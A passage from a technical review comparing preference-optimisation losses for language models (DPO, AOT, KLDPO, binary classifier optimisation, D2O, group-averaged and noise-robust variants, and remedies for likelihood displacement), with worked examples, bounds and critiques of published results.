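DPO's loss cannot be lower than the loss on sorted rewards. This follows from the optimal transport result that Melnyk and colleagues use for AOT, which says that matching by rank gives the lowest average loss, because DPO's pairs are one possible matching. If AOT sorts only within batches, its loss lies between the fully sorted loss and DPO's, since batch-wise sorting is also a permitted matching. The same argument places the loss of paired AOT between the loss on averaged rewards and DPO's, because paired AOT without sorting is DPO. Either paired or unpaired AOT can have the lower loss.

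Theorem 1 pairs every preferred response with every rejected one, instead of using either of these matchings. In the example, this adds margins of −5 and 1 to the observed −6 and 2, and the average DPO loss over all four is 2.86. This average can be above or below DPO's loss on the observed pairs, but it is never below the sorted loss.

For the worst case, imagine an adversary who changes how often each pair occurs, at a cost equal to the KL divergence from the observed frequencies. The adversary maximises

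average loss under P − KL( P ‖ observed ).

This is the RLHF objective with β = 1, with the loss in place of the reward and the observed data in place of the reference policy. The maximum is therefore the logarithm of the partition function, log(average of exp(loss)). If the frequencies are left unchanged, the penalty is zero and the objective equals DPO's loss, so the maximum is at least DPO's loss.

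For KLDPO, Xu and colleagues limit the divergence instead of penalising it, which leaves the order of the losses unchanged. In the example, the penalty of weight 1 gives the two pairs weights of 0.997 and 0.003, a divergence of 0.67 from equal frequencies. An adversary limited to a divergence of 0.67 would choose the same weights, and the worst-case loss would be 5.99, since no penalty is subtracted.

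Neither the classification loss nor the worst-case loss bounds the other in general. The worst-case loss is higher in the table, but when all rewards are zero, as at the start of training, it is 0.69 and the classification loss is 1.39.

### Binary classifier optimisation

The classification loss comes from a practical problem. Users of a deployed model often press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on a single answer, and such data contain no pairs. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, train the policy as a classifier that predicts which button the user pressed, with the implicit reward r as its score:

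L_BCE = average of −log σ(r_w) + average of −log σ(−r_l).

Here r_w is the implicit reward of an approved response and r_l that of a disapproved one. Their Theorem 1 states that this loss is always greater than DPO's on the same data. The proof sets a = exp(−r_w) and b = exp(r_l). DPO's loss for the pair is log(1 + ab), and the classification loss is

log( (1 + a)(1 + b) ) = log( 1 + ab + a + b ),

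which is larger because a and b are positive.

The classification loss is an upper bound on DPO's loss itself, so if it reaches 0.1, DPO's loss on the same responses is below 0.1. Every wrongly ordered pair contributes at least 0.69 to DPO's loss, so at most 14% of the pairs can still be in the wrong order. A low D2O loss does not guarantee this.

Jung and colleagues measure the tightness of their bound by a + b, which they call the error term. They argue that it shrinks during training as approved responses gain reward and disapproved ones lose it. To shrink it further, they subtract a constant δ from every reward before classification. The bound still holds because subtracting δ from both rewards leaves DPO's margin unchanged. For a single pair, the best δ is halfway between the two rewards. With unpaired data, they use the midpoint between the average rewards of approved and disapproved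 responses, which they track with a moving average.

In the example with four responses, the midpoint is 0.5, and subtracting it lowers the classification loss from 3.75 to 3.63. DPO's loss is 3.06, so most of the gap remains. Choosing the best δ for each pair would lower the classification loss to 3.36.

The error term is not the gap itself, which is

log( 1 + (a + b) / (1 + ab) ).

At a fixed margin, ab is constant, so a smaller error term means a smaller gap, which is all the choice of δ requires. Across pairs with different margins, a smaller error term can accompany a larger gap. The pair with rewards of −4 and 2 has an error term of 62 and a gap of 0.14, while the pair with rewards of 3 and 1 has an error term of 2.8 and a gap of 1.23. A falling error term during training is therefore weak evidence that the classification loss is approaching DPO's.

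The looseness of the bound is also partly useful, because the unshifted classification loss changes when every implicit reward falls by the same amount, while the losses for DPO, D2O with α = β, and AOT do not. If the preferred response has a reward of −10 and the rejected one −14, both have become much less likely than under the reference. DPO's loss is only 0.018, while the classification loss is 10.0. Setting the reward shift δ to the midpoint, −12, lowers the classification loss to 0.25, which tightens the bound by removing most of the penalty on likelihood displacement.

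The theorem requires both averages to come from the same prompts, a condition that real feedback rarely meets. A model that writes well and codes badly will get most of its approvals on writing prompts and most of its disapprovals on coding prompts. Jung and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the loss on each disapproved response by p⁺(x) / p⁻(x), the frequency of its prompt among approvals divided by its frequency among disapprovals. If writing prompts make up 60% of the approvals and 20% of the disapprovals, and the rest are coding prompts, a disapproved piece of writing gets a weight of 3 and a disapproved piece of code gets 0.5. They estimate the ratio using a small text-embedding model followed by logistic regression. The correction assumes that the two datasets differ only in their mix of prompts.

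Jung and colleagues tested the reward shift on ordinary paired data, where the prompts match by construction. They trained StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B on two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, with GPT-4 as the judge. Plain classification did worse than DPO. Adding the reward shift improved it considerably in all four combinations of model and dataset, and it then beat DPO in two of them, StableLM on Anthropic-HH and Mistral on UltraFeedback.

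Both versions are upper bounds on the same DPO loss, so that property can't explain why one trained clearly better models than the other. The tighter bound did better, as Jung and colleagues expected, but that expectation is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere in the paper that the error term has no significant effect on training with real data. The shift also changes how strongly each response influences the update, so the experiment doesn't show that tightness caused the difference.

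### Robustness in the other direction

A method that is robust to noisy labels need not be an upper bound on DPO. KLDPO's adversary gives more weight to pairs with a high loss. But a high loss may mean that the label is wrong, and then the pair should get less weight. Replacing the adversary with an ally, who looks for the most favourable frequencies at the same cost, leads to

−log( average of exp(−loss) ).

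This expression is never above DPO's loss, by Jensen's inequality. Since exp(−loss) = σ(z), it equals the negative log of the average preference probability, which is the right side of D2O's Theorem 1 written as a loss. In the example it is 0.82, lower than every value in the table.

Dr.DPO and KLDPO are both called distributionally robust, but their losses probably lie on opposite sides of DPO's. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which introduced Dr.DPO, presents it as distributionally robust optimisation, which suggests a worst-case loss and hence an upper bound on DPO's. Dr.DPO is meant to reduce the influence of noisy pairs, though, and a loss that does so by shifting weight from high-loss pairs to low-loss ones lies below DPO's.

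### What a bound implies about training

An inequality between two losses does not by itself show that one has less gradient noise or converges faster. Adding 1 to DPO's loss gives an upper bound on it but leaves every gradient unchanged. Halving the loss gives a lower bound, since the loss is never negative, and halves every gradient. This is equivalent to halving the learning rate in plain gradient descent, and makes almost no difference to optimisers such as Adam that rescale the gradient. When plotted, the halved loss would also fluctuate half as much, even if the policy had learned the same thing.

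At the start of training, all five losses in the table have the same gradient on the same responses. All implicit rewards are zero at that point, and the slope of −log σ at zero is −1/2 whether the rewards enter it one at a time, in pairs or as averages. The adversary's weights are also equal, because the losses it weights are equal. The first step of gradient descent is therefore the same for all five, although the classification loss starts at 1.39 and the other four at 0.69. The gradients differ only once the rewards have moved away from zero.

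They can then become large. Suppose four annotators compare the same two responses, and three prefer y₁ while one prefers y₂. Let the margin z now be the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂, and suppose the policy can set both rewards freely. Each loss then has its minimum at its own value of z.

| Loss | Best value of z |
|---|---|
| Averaged rewards | None: the loss keeps falling as z grows |
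| Sorted rewards | None: the loss keeps falling as z grows |
| DPO | 1.10 |
| Binary classification | 2.20 |
| Worst case, KL penalty of weight 1 | 0.55 |

The DPO loss is minimised where σ(z) = 0.75, the share of annotators who prefer y₁. With averaged rewards, the dissenting label cancels one of the other three, leaving a combined margin of z/2, and the loss keeps falling as z grows. Sorting has a similar effect because it pairs the dissenter's preferred response with an identical copy on the rejected side, where their difference is zero. The classification and worst-case losses both lie above the DPO loss, but classification doubles the optimal margin and the worst case halves it, so the order of the losses does not determine whether the optimal margin rises or falls.

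This example also shows how minimising a lower bound can go wrong. At z = 10, the averaged-rewards loss is 0.007, close to zero, but DPO's loss on the same labels is 2.50, far above both its minimum of 0.56 and its starting value of 0.69. As z increases further, the averaged-rewards loss approaches zero while DPO's loss grows without limit. The variance limit does not prevent this, because the spread of the margins grows with z.

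D2O's one-sided labels make direct contradictions of this kind less common, but an anchor can still resemble a response that annotators rejected. The inequality does not show whether averaging then helps by diluting a wrong label or hurts by ignoring a correct one.

For any given policy, D2O's loss is lower than DPO's. Duan and colleagues trained a model with DPO on the same responses as D2O, found that it was more harmful than the D2O model, and described the result as "empirically justifying our theoretical analysis". But the experiment can't confirm the bound, because it compares two different policies, each trained on its own loss. The bound would still hold if the DPO model had been less harmful.

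## Averaging, gradient noise and wrong labels

The argument that D2O trains with less noise is based on its gradient, not on the bound. D2O averages several anchor responses before applying σ, and Duan and colleagues expect this to dilute harmful anchors and wrong labels. To isolate the effect of averaging, we need to compare D2O with DPO on the same responses.

### How averaging changes the weights

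For n pairs with margins z₁, …, zₙ and an average margin m, the gradients are

DPO: −(1/n) · Σ σ(−zᵢ) · ∇zᵢ

averaged loss: −(1/n) · Σ σ(−m) · ∇zᵢ.

The two gradients differ only in their weights, which are all 0.5 at the start of training, so they begin equally noisy. If one method makes faster or smoother progress in the first few steps, the cause must be something else, such as different responses, more responses per step or a different learning rate. The weights then separate gradually, because the slope of σ never exceeds one quarter. While all margins lie within 0.4 of their average, each weight stays within 0.1 of the weight at the average margin.

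Once the margins have spread out, the difference can be large.

| Margins of the two pairs | DPO's weights | Weight of both pairs after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| −6 and 2 | 0.998 and 0.119 | 0.881 |
| 6 and −2 | 0.002 and 0.881 | 0.119 |

In the top row, DPO gives the pair at −6 more than eight times the weight of the other. If that pair is mislabelled, the wrong label mostly determines the gradient step. Averaging removes this imbalance, but mainly by raising the weight of the pair at 2, and the mislabelled pair still gets 0.881. In the bottom row, averaging cuts the weight of the wrongly ordered pair from 0.881 to 0.119. Averaging therefore sharply reduces the weight of a possibly mislabelled pair only when the rest of its group already has large positive margins, which is never the case early in training.

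The same arithmetic applies if the label is right but the pair is hard. DPO would then give extra weight to the example the policy can learn the most from, and averaging would remove that weighting.

No loss can avoid this trade-off completely when each pair has only one label. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) considers a judge who knows the true margin d of a comparison and must decide from one label whether that label was flipped. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely, the judge is wrong with probability at least 1 / (1 + exp(|d|)), which is 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. Identifying every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of about log n, or about 10 for 20,000 pairs.

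Averaging treats several labels on the same comparison like a majority vote, as in the earlier example with four annotators. This helps if the outvoted labels are mistakes but hurts if they reflect a real minority opinion.

### Do the other anchors smooth out a harmful one?

Duan and colleagues write that if one anchor is harmful, the others will smooth out its gradient. DPO also averages gradients over the pairs in a batch, so D2O mostly changes the number of responses in each step. With 11 anchors and one rejected response per prompt, a batch of 32 prompts contains 384 responses, compared with 64 for DPO.

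Adding more anchors also leaves the average error unchanged. If a fifth of all anchors are harmful, a fifth of the upward push goes to harmful text on average, whether a prompt has one anchor or eleven. The extra anchors only reduce how much this share varies between prompts, from either all or none with one anchor to usually near a fifth with eleven.

How much it reduces the variation depends on how similar the anchors are. If each anchor's gradient has variance v and any two have correlation c, the variance of their average is

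v · [ (1 − c) / K + c ].

For independent anchors this is v/K, or 0.09v for K = 11. At a correlation of 0.3 it is 0.36v, about what three independent anchors would give, and no number of anchors brings it below 0.3v. D2O's anchors answer the same question and come mostly from one model, so some correlation is likely. Self-BLEU, a measure of word overlap within a set of texts, was 30.44 for D2O's training data and 21.19 for the human-labelled pairs. The full human dataset, with far more responses per prompt than those pairs, scored only 21.95, so the number of responses per prompt does not explain the difference. (Word overlap is only a rough guide to how correlated the gradients are.)

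Each prompt has only one rejected response, so averaging over anchors cannot remove the noise that response adds. Suppose that at the start of training an anchor and a rejected response each contribute a variance of 1, independently. One pair then has a variance of 2. Averaging over eleven independent anchors lowers the total to 1.09, and infinitely many would lower it to 1, so averaging can at most halve the variance. If the same twelve responses were arranged as six DPO pairs from different prompts, their average gradient would have a variance of 0.33. For a fixed number of responses per step, using more prompts therefore reduces noise more than using more anchors, provided that enough labelled prompts exist.

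There is a second source of noise. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) splits the variance of DPO's gradient into a part from the direction of each pair's gradient and a part from its weight. The weight part is zero at the start of training and grows as margins spread. Averaging the anchors reduces variation in the weight within a prompt but leaves differences between prompts. Low variance can also mean that there is little to learn from a prompt. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a bound that forces a prompt's DPO gradient to be small when preferences between its responses hardly vary.

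D2O is partly protected against wrong labels because it discards the human-preferred response. A wrong label can still push down the better response, but it cannot push up the worse one. This protection comes from the choice of data, so D2O with a single anchor has it too.

Duan and colleagues' ablations help separate the effect of the data from that of the averaging. Two reward models scored the answers, and GPT-4 compared them with the original Alpaca model's answers.

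| Version | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.82 |
| DPO loss on D2O's responses | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.40 |
| D2O, anchors generated without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.81 |

When the moral instructions were removed, almost all of the reduction in harmfulness disappeared, even though the loss still averaged over the anchors. Averaging did not fix two problems with anchors generated without these instructions: they may be harmful, and they resemble the policy's own output, so their gradients nearly cancel one another.

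Replacing D2O's loss with DPO's on the same responses had a smaller effect. Harmfulness was 1.30 points worse and helpfulness 1.29 points better, so D2O's loss seems to have reduced harmfulness at the expense of helpfulness, though GPT-4 preferred the model trained with it. It is not obvious why the losses differ even this much. In the earlier example with anchor log-ratios of 4, 1 and −2, DPO's weights are 0.21, 0.27 and 0.33, while D2O's weight is 0.27 for all three. At β = 0.1, the weights diverge substantially only if the log-ratios differ by tens of units. Either training produced such spreads, or the runs differed in something else, such as the number of responses per step.

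The number of anchors, K, also mattered. With K = 1 there is nothing to average, and D2O with α = β is DPO with a generated response in the preferred position. That version was less harmful than DPO on the human pairs, but much less helpful. Harmlessness and helpfulness both improved with more anchors and peaked at K = 9.

### Comparing groups with groups

*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) averages over both the chosen and the rejected responses, which also reduces the noise from rejected responses. Its aim was to improve qualities that a single response cannot have. For example, if a user asks for a random digit, any digit is a good answer, but a model that always answers 7 is faulty.

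They define the probability of a group as the geometric mean of its responses' probabilities, so that its size does not matter. DPO's derivation then gives the group a reward equal to the average implicit reward of its members. For k preferred and k rejected responses, the multi-sample DPO (mDPO) loss is

−log σ( average implicit reward of the preferred group − average implicit reward of the rejected group ).

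Multi-sample IPO (mIPO) uses the same averages in IPO's squared loss. When k = 1, the multi-sample methods reduce to the original ones. A group's reward is the average of its members' rewards, so it cannot include a separate bonus for variety. If every digit has the same reward, a group of three 7s gets the same reward as a group of 3, 5 and 7. The loss can promote variety only by changing the probabilities of individual responses.

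A small sample of each group gives a biased estimate of the loss. Suppose mIPO's averaged gap is on target, so the true loss is 0, but the gap between one preferred and one rejected log-ratio has a variance of 4. The squared loss then averages 4 with one response per side and 1 with four. Wang and colleagues prove that subtracting each group's sample variance, divided by the number of responses per side, k, removes this bias. The mDPO loss has no such simple correction because it takes the logarithm of σ, so its sampled value stays too high on average by a Jensen gap, which shrinks as k grows. In a simulation, the corrected estimator had a lower error than the uncorrected one for small samples and performed similarly for larger ones.

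Wang and colleagues also show that the variance of the estimated squared loss falls as 1/k. Their formula implies that it falls as 1/k² when the gap equals its target. Both rates hold only if the responses are independent, and both apply to the value of mIPO's loss, not to the gradient of mDPO.

In the random-number task, Llama-3-8B was trained on about 3,000 pairs of groups, with evenly distributed numbers as the preferred group. mDPO's output was more varied than DPO's on 80% of 100 test prompts, and mIPO's was more varied than IPO's on 95%. All four methods needed an added supervised term on the preferred numbers, because without it the model tended to produce numbers outside the requested range. Another task involved stories, with training data from over 8,000 prompts, and a third involved images of people in various occupations.

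| Task and measure | DPO | mDPO | IPO | mIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story quality out of 14, k = 3 | 10.57 | 10.67 | 10.62 | 11.19 |
| Story quality out of 14, k = 5 | 10.57 | 11.48 | 10.62 | 10.81 |
| Distance from an even mix of genres, k = 3 | 0.170 | 0.126 | 0.125 | 0.094 |
| Distance from an even mix of genres, k = 5 | 0.170 | 0.142 | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| Gender diversity in images, k = 6 | 0.283 | 0.353 | – | – |
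| Race diversity in images, k = 6 | 0.447 | 0.516 | – | – |

The group methods did better than the single-sample methods in every row, although a larger k was not always better. In the image task, plain supervised fine-tuning scored 0.318 and 0.454, above DPO on both measures, while the original model scored 0.110 and 0.124. Most of the improvement therefore came from the balanced training images. In the story task, the single-sample methods trained on one response from each set and the group methods trained on k, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of more data.

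In the most informative experiment, Wang and colleagues collected five answers per prompt from Llama-3-70B and five from Llama-3-8B, and labelled the larger model's answers as preferred every time. Some of these labels are wrong, because the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer, but labels are wrong less often when they compare the average quality of each group. For example, suppose the larger model's answers are better by 1 point on average, and the difference between single answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The label is then right for 69% of single pairs and 87% of comparisons between groups of five.

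With these labels, mDPO and mIPO clearly beat DPO and IPO. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o label the pairs and groups directly, using a fifth of the data to save money. With GPT-4o's labels, grouping barely helped, and k = 2 was only slightly better than k = 1. With the original labels on the same task, k = 2 and k = 3 both beat k = 1. Models trained on GPT-4o's labels were much better at every k, but the gap narrowed as k grew.

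This is good evidence that averaging can compensate for wrong labels, and evidence against the idea that lower gradient noise is valuable in itself. If it were, groups should also have won with the cleaner labels, especially as they contained more responses. Averaging helps when one source is better on average and individual answers vary independently. It doesn't help when an annotator flips the label of a whole group, because every response in the group is then on the wrong side.

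### DPO with flipped labels

*PORT* (2026) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of the labels in common preference datasets are wrong. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in a sample from UltraFeedback, though this doesn't prove that those labels are wrong.

Flipping a random share ε of the labels multiplies DPO's average gradient at the start of training by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of labels flipped, the average gradient shrinks to 0.4 of its original size, but each pair's gradient is as large as before, so the noise remains. Restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio takes at least 1/0.4², or about six, times as many pairs.

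Luo and colleagues measured the damage from flipped labels by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with three random seeds per setting. The table gives win rates in per cent against DPO trained on the unflipped labels, as judged by a reward model.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
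| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

cDPO and rDPO both received the true flip rate. With ℓ(z) for −log σ(z), their losses are

cDPO: (1 − ε) · ℓ(z) + ε · ℓ(−z)

rDPO: [ (1 − ε) · ℓ(z) − ε · ℓ(−z) ] / (1 − 2ε).

rDPO's loss, averaged over random flips, equals DPO's loss on the unflipped labels. Its gradients are larger than DPO's. At ε = 0.3 and a margin of 4, DPO's weight is 0.02 and rDPO's is 0.77, while cDPO pushes the margin back down. The best of these three methods is thus the one with the largest gradients, which again suggests that the damage comes from a wrong average direction more than from noise. But rDPO may also gain simply by pushing margins further. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, found the same order (rDPO, then DPO, then cDPO) on three of four models when they had flipped no labels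 at all.

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO treat each pair separately. PLC-DPO mixes the losses for a correct, a reversed and a tied label according to the pair's margin. RW-DPO gives every pair a weight of 1 and lowers it only when the model clearly contradicts the label. A weight below one half reverses the label's direction. Both methods kept their win rates steady as more labels were flipped. They also beat DPO when no flips were added, so they must do more than undo added flips, perhaps by correcting errors in the original data.

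Neither RW-DPO nor PLC-DPO identifies wrong labels very accurately. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the correct ones, and at best half of its flags were right. The evidence on PLC-DPO conflicts. In its own evaluation, the average flip probability was 0.473 for flipped pairs and 0.197 for the others. But when Luo and colleagues applied its formula to the finished model, they found the correction spread evenly over the two groups. By then, the policy may have learned many of the wrong labels. Both methods also depend on margins, which carry no information at the start of training. In *PLC-DPO*, the first fifth of training accounts for only 1.9% of the total correction.

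Liu and colleagues instead limit the influence of high-loss pairs. They found that DPO's gradient is spread fairly evenly over a batch early in training and later concentrates on a few pairs, as expected from the weights. As it concentrates, accuracy on validation pairs stagnates or falls. Their method, CompassDPO, pulls the highest losses in each batch towards a threshold and, after a warm-up, mixes in the reversed label for a few pairs. They trained Pythia-2.8B on a version of the safety dataset that D2O uses, and measured how often a classifier judged the model's answers unsafe.

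| Method | No flips, % unsafe | 30% flips, % unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1 | 69.1 |
| Dr.DPO | 17.0 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 13.0 | 22.1 |

Limiting the losses helped more than mixing labels. Performance dropped when Liu and colleagues made the limit too strict, which they attribute to suppressing hard but informative pairs. Most of the advantage over DPO was present before they flipped any labels, so it may reflect errors in the original dataset or some other effect of the changed weights. Dr.DPO and DPO were also much closer in Kim and colleagues' experiment on UltraFeedback, so Dr.DPO's large lead does not carry over to every setting.

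Luo, Liu, Kim and their colleagues did not test a group-averaged loss on flipped labels. Random flips would also be the easy case for averaging, because independent errors partly cancel, while errors with a common cause do not. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) simulates errors with a common cause by flipping labels according to length, as if annotators preferred short answers. Its method gives less weight to pairs whose margin changes sharply when the policy changes slightly. The method ordered test pairs more accurately than earlier noise-robust methods under both random and length-based flips.

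## Collapse, and whether a distributional loss prevents it

Duan and colleagues write that D2O avoids collapse by using the model's own responses as anchors. Collapse could mean either of two failures, and the anchors may not help equally with both.

In likelihood displacement, the preferred responses become less probable while the margin grows. A large fall in a response's log-probability can be a small change per token. For example, a fall of 20 spread over 200 tokens lowers the probability of each token by only about 10%. Users may notice nothing if the lost probability goes to paraphrases of the same answer, but if it goes to wrong answers or gibberish, the model has lost ability, and benchmarks or samples of its text will show that. A model can also lose ability without any displacement, for example by memorising the preferred responses and getting worse at other tasks.

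### Early accounts

*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds on several 2024 accounts of displacement. *Smaug* (Pal and colleagues) showed that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response, especially when the two responses in a pair are similar. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng and colleagues) found that DPO tends to lower the probability of rejected responses rather than raise that of preferred ones, and that the outcome depends heavily on the fine-tuned model it starts from. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin and colleagues) studied single-token responses and showed that the lost probability can go to undesirable outputs.

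Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, make a related argument about the shape of the loss. They correctly note that DPO's loss approaches zero as the rejected response's probability does, whatever probability the preferred response has, as long as that stays above zero. They also point out that the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability contains the factor 1/π(y_l | x), and conclude that updates become unbounded as this probability vanishes. That conclusion does not carry over to a network, because training changes the weights rather than changing the probabilities directly. The gradient of a probability with respect to the weights is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the factor cancels.

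### When both probabilities fall

Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of log π(y_w | x) and log π(y_l | x) with respect to the network's weights. A small DPO step on one pair moves the weights in the direction s_w − s_l. The two log-probabilities then change in proportion to

preferred: |s_w|² − s_w · s_l

rejected: s_w · s_l − |s_l|².

The difference between these changes is |s_w − s_l|², which is never negative, so the margin cannot shrink. But the preferred response still becomes less likely whenever s_w · s_l exceeds |s_w|². This can happen only when the rejected response has the longer gradient and the two gradients point in similar directions.

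Suppose the log-probability gradients have length 1 for the preferred response and 2 for the rejected one, with a cosine of 0.8 between them. The preferred log-probability then falls by 0.6 units and the rejected one by 2.4, so the margin grows by 1.8.

The preferred response can become less likely during training because the responses share weights. If each response had its own adjustable score and a softmax turned these scores into probabilities, |s_w|² − s_w · s_l would equal 1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l). This is never negative, so a step on a single pair could not lower the preferred response's probability. In a network, an update that makes the rejected response less likely also affects similar text.

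Jian and colleagues derive the same one-step changes for probabilities instead of log-probabilities, which multiplies each change by the response's current probability. They state that the preferred response's probability always changes at least as favourably as the rejected one's. This is true of log-probabilities but not of probabilities. If the preferred and rejected responses in the example have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, the changes are proportional to −0.30 and −0.024, so the preferred response's probability falls far more.

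They also tested where the probability goes. For the question "11 × 12 = ?", they sampled 500 answers from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and trained on five likely correct answers and five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's most likely answer. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, but the omitted answer also became more likely. They would have missed this if they had tracked only the responses in the training data. The experiment covers one prompt, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often.

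### Rebalancing the two pushes

DPO pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down with equal weight. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, ask what happens when the weights differ. Let d_w be the weight on the preferred response, d_l the weight on the rejected one, and ρ the cosine between their gradients. When ρ is positive, the preferred response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise if

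ρ · |s_l| / |s_w| ≤ d_w / d_l ≤ |s_l| / ( ρ · |s_w| ).

They call this range the disentanglement band. Both responses become less likely below the band and more likely above it. In the example, the band runs from 1.6 to 2.5, so DPO's ratio, which is always 1, lies below it.

The band narrows as ρ approaches 1, which fits Pal and colleagues' observation that displacement is worst when the two responses are similar.

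Chen and colleagues' remedy, reward calibration, multiplies the two pushes by factors that set their ratio to |s_l| / |s_w|, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. To save compute, they estimate the gradient lengths from the output layer and smooth them over steps. In the example, calibration changes the ratio to 2, so the preferred log-probability now rises by 0.28 units and the rejected one falls by 0.57. Protecting the preferred response therefore cuts the growth of this pair's margin by about half, from 1.8 units to 0.85.

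Some losses adjust the ratio automatically. The binary classification loss weights the preferred response by σ(−r_w) and the rejected one by σ(r_l), where r is the implicit reward. If r_w falls to −2 and r_l to −4, the ratio of the weights rises to 49, and training strongly favours raising the probability of the preferred response. In Chen and colleagues' measurements on Mistral-7B, a loss of this form kept the ratio inside the band, while DPO lowered the probability of both responses.

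They also compared scores on six benchmarks after training Mistral-7B. The table shows the scores on four of them and the average of all six, in per cent. DDRO is another loss that treats the two responses separately.

| Method | MMLU-Pro | BBH | ARC | GSM8K | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.66 | 29.12 | 22.70 | 37.60 | 24.26 |
| DPO, calibrated | 30.31 | 44.83 | 60.92 | 38.21 | 36.44 |
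| DDRO | 11.66 | 29.12 | 22.70 | 0.00 | 16.53 |
| DDRO, calibrated | 30.26 | 44.78 | 60.84 | 38.13 | 36.34 |
| Binary classification | 30.33 | 44.72 | 60.75 | 37.83 | 36.39 |

The evidence that calibration prevents a loss of ability is weaker than it first appears, because uncalibrated DPO and DDRO have identical scores on MMLU-Pro, BBH and ARC, to the second decimal place. Two separately trained models are unlikely to agree so exactly unless both gave the same useless answers. DDRO's 0% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fits that explanation, but DPO's 37.60% does not, because it is about the same as for the models that did not collapse. A mistake in the evaluation or the table therefore seems possible for DPO, and almost all of its 12-point gain from calibration comes from those three tests.

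Other results suggest a smaller effect. TI-DPO, a variant that Chen and colleagues give the same weights as DPO, averaged 36.20% on Mistral-7B without calibration. Calibration raised DPO's average from 44.80% to 45.28% on Qwen2.5-7B. On Pythia-2.8B, it raised the average from 26.91% to between 28.43% and 28.95%, depending on the smoothing. Calibration probably helps runs that are going badly and makes little difference otherwise.

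If the scores are right, DDRO's failure also shows that separating the two responses is not enough. Its push against a rejected response becomes infinite if that response becomes twice as likely as it is under the reference model, and this may have ruined the run.

### Putting a floor under the preferred response

Cho and colleagues limit how much the policy can gain from lowering the rejected response. Their method, bounded DPO (BDPO), replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture of the policy and the reference. Writing R for π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x), the margin becomes

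z = β · log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β · log( λR + 1 − λ ).

In BDPO with λ = 0.5, lowering the probability of the rejected response, even to zero, adds at most β · log 2 to the margin, or about 0.07 at β = 0.1. In DPO, the corresponding term has no upper limit. Once BDPO reaches its limit, it can lower the loss further only by raising the probability of the preferred response.

For a single pair, this limits how far the preferred response's probability can fall. The margin starts at zero, so it stays non-negative if the loss never rises above its initial value. The preferred response's log-ratio is then at least log(λR + 1 − λ), which is at least log(1 − λ), so its probability cannot fall below (1 − λ) times its reference value. At λ = 0.5, the limit is half the reference value. With many pairs, the loss on an individual pair may rise even as training lowers the average loss, so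 the limit is no longer guaranteed for every preferred response.

BDPO also changes the ratio of the two pushes, to 1 + (1 − λ) / (λR). At λ = 0.5 the ratio starts at 2 and reaches 11 once the rejected response has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability. In the earlier example, where the band ends at 2.5, the rejected response would stop falling at two thirds of its reference probability if the gradients stayed the same. The floor therefore has a drawback, because BDPO may leave bad responses more likely than DPO would.

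Of the two older remedies, DPO-Positive (DPOP), from Pal and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the margin when the preferred response falls below its reference probability, and DPO+NLL adds a supervised loss on the preferred response with weight α. Cho and colleagues object that this supervised loss dominates at common settings. At β = 0.1 and α = 1, it pushes up the preferred response's probability twenty times as strongly as DPO does at the start of training, and the ratio grows as the margin increases.

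To compare the dynamics, they trained the half-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO lowered both log-probabilities, while the other three methods raised the preferred one. DPO+NLL pushed it towards certainty and, like DPO, moved far from the reference. BDPO and DPOP stayed close. For the benchmarks, the team trained models on full-size datasets, with these scores in per cent:

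| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO+NLL | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO leads in each column, but the margins are small, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 25% has a sampling error of almost two percentage points. DPO improved on the supervised model, which scored 23.03% on IFEval, so whatever displacement DPO caused in that run did not show up as a lower IFEval score.

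Jian and colleagues did find such a loss. They fine-tuned two small models on GSM8K, then trained them further with either DPO or their own method, which keeps the supervised loss close to its minimum while optimising preferences. They call this method bilevel because one optimisation problem contains another.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, % correct | Llama-3.2-1B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
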